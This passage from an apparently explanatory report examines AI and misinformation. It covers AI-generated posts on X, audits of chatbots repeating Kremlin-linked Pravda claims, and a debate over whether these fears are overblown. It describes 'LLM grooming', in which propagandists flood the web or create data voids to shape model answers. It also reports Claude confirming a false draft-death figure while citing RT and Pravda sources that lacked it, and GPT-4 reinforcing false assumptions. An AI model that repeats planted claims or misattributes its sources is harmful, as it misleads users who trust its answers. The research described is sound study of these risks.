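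The study did not measure citations. Only about 760 of the AI-generated posts had no attached media, less than 1% of all the posts, and some of these linked to pictures or videos elsewhere. Text with citations was therefore probably a small part of the AI-generated misinformation identified in the notes. But Community Notes cover only what users notice, and a paragraph with three invented references has few signs that a model wrote it, so it is harder to spot than a deepfake of a famous politician. If users flagged only the references as false, the post would count as ordinary misinformation.

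The AI-generated posts received 16% more reposts and 12% more views than other misleading posts, after Drolsbach and colleagues adjusted for topic, media, follower count and other differences. Some of this gap may also arise because AI-generated posts tended to come from smaller accounts, and a small account's post may have to spread widely before anyone adds a note correcting it.

### Chatbots and Kremlin claims

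Propaganda can also reach people through chatbots' answers. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that chatbots repeated false claims from the Pravda network, a group of Kremlin-linked websites, in 33% of answers. NewsGuard suggested that Russia was "grooming" the models by flooding the web with falsehoods for them to absorb.

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) reports much lower rates. In April 2025 the researchers asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions, repeating each one four times in Britain and four times in Switzerland. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) referred to a Pravda site. Only four answers used a Pravda site to support a false claim. Most of the other 30 included warnings about the claims, but about a third presented the sites among conflicting reports, which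 could still make the sites seem credible.

The researchers attribute the references to data voids, subjects on which few reliable sources exist. The 34 references came in response to narrow questions. NewsGuard's questions produced 14, and the researchers' own questions about details found only in Pravda stories produced 20. The researchers argue that if the Pravda network had thoroughly influenced the models, its sites should also have appeared in answers to broader questions.

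This is good evidence against widespread influence, but it doesn't rule out deliberate manipulation. A propagandist who invents a detail creates a data void, because no reliable outlet has written about something that never happened. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that people can create data voids on purpose.

In 2026 NewsGuard reported that Claude, answering a leading question, had confirmed a false claim that 450 Ukrainians die every month crossing a river into Hungary to avoid the draft. Ukrainian officials had put the total for all the country's borders at 70 in four years. According to the news site Decode39, the false figure was attributed to Human Rights Watch. Claude cited a Pravda site and an article from the Russian state-funded outlet RT that did not contain the figure.

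Decode39 also reports that Claude cited Russian state-linked sources much more often than in seven earlier audits, when it did so for 4% of comparable prompts. The new test covered only 20 false claims, ten of them Russian, and used the free version of Claude. Researchers chose the questions for both this test and the 2025 audit, so neither can show how often ordinary users receive such answers.

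### Whether fears are overblown

In *Misinformation reloaded?*, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argue that fears about AI and misinformation are exaggerated. People already have access to more misinformation than they want, so producing more of it should make little difference. Personalised messages still have to reach their targets, and political messages rarely persuade many people.

Their argument about quality applies to citations. They accept that scientific-looking references can make a text more credible, but point out that propagandists could already add them without AI. Most people in wealthy democracies also read mainstream news and see little misinformation, however well written it is. Reliable news is so much more common that AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable news to offset the difference.

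Newer evidence supports this argument better for propaganda than for honest mistakes. Hardly anyone read the French agency's thousands of articles. OpenAI traced six posts on X from another operation to a single request. One, posted by an account with over 600,000 followers, got more than 150,000 views, while another, posted by an account with 827 followers, got 57. The same model wrote the text, so the difference was probably due mostly to the accounts.

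The argument is weaker where propaganda gets into mainstream outlets. Articles under Godsin's name appeared on established African news sites, where readers had less reason to be suspicious. A doctorate and a think tank affiliation may help persuade an editor to publish an article, even if readers ignore those credentials. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence comes mostly from wealthy democracies and that the effects could be worse elsewhere.

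Simon and colleagues said less about errors that AI gives to well-intentioned users. They noted that GPT-4 avoided many of its predecessors' mistakes, and saw no clear way for the remaining ones to spread and seriously harm society. But GPT-4 still reinforced more than a third of the false assumptions in Guo, Xu and Ritter's test, and researchers have since published papers with invented references on a large scale. Simon and colleagues also expected publishers to keep AI errors under control, though they worried that some might fail, and hallucinated claims in AI-written American newspaper articles suggest that some have.
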